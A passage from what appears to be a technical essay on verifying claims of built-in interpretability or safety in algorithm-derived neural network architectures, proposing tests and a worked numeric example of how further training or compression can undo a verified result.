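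A more radical objection is that ordinary networks don't need a derived architecture to be readable. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that most neurons are readable as they stand, in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an early image model, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data. If this holds up, a derived architecture's head start matters less. The result also suggests that architecture affects readability even when it isn't derived from an algorithm. But readable neurons are still some way from a known objective, which the four-premise argument needs.

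Current evidence suggests that partial structure is worth building in when its drawbacks are small and someone intends to test it. It can mislead if it replaces testing, because an unfaithful module network produces the same tidy program as a faithful one.

### What a designer would have to state, test and retest

A claim of built-in interpretability or safety should start with a specification that names the algorithm, the settings that training may change, and the objective, including any learned terms. The specification should also include the solver and its stopping rule, since changing either can change the answer. It should state whether any guarantee covers an average over the training distribution, every possible input, or only an input that the network checks as it runs. Finally, the designer should explain how the safety property follows from the objective, because without that explanation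 the rest can be true and still not support the safety claim.

The right test depends on the claim. If the claim is about what a layer does, the tester should measure the objective immediately before and after that layer, using the same parameters. If it is about the solution, the tester should compare the network's output with that of an independent solver run to convergence. Claims about stability require longer runs and different starting states. Two more checks test for problems that the learned parts can hide. One is to bypass the algorithm and see whether performance falls. If it doesn't, the algorithm doesn't explain the network's answers. The other is to change an intermediate value, such as a concept or a module's output, and see whether the final answer changes as the value's stated meaning predicts. All of these tests should include inputs unlike the training data, which would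 expose a wrong objective.

Passing the tests once isn't enough, because further training can undo the result without changing the algorithm. In the one-number energy example, suppose the network takes two gradient steps of size 0.6 from zero, the signal has variance 0.8, and the noise has variance 0.533. The best multiple of the input is then 0.6, and training sets r² to 0.667. The network outputs 0.6x, which is also the exact minimum of the energy, so it passes every test. The learned r² even has its textbook meaning, the noise variance divided by the signal variance.

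Suppose someone then continues training on cleaner data, with a noise variance of 0.2 as in the original example. The network does its new task as well as any multiple of the input can, and both layers are still exact gradient steps. But r² has fallen to 0.11, so the network stops short of its minimum and fails the solution and continuation tests, as it did in that example. The learned number also no longer means what it did. You couldn't detect any of these changes from the code or the task score.

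Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that further training can make a learned objective differ from the intended one. Restrictions on the weights are more robust, because continued training can't remove them if the designer keeps the same parametrization. They can still fail when the network is compressed. For example, rounding a monotone network's weights to 4 bits stopped its solver from converging. A designer would therefore have to repeat the tests after any fine-tuning, compression or change of solver, on the version people will use.
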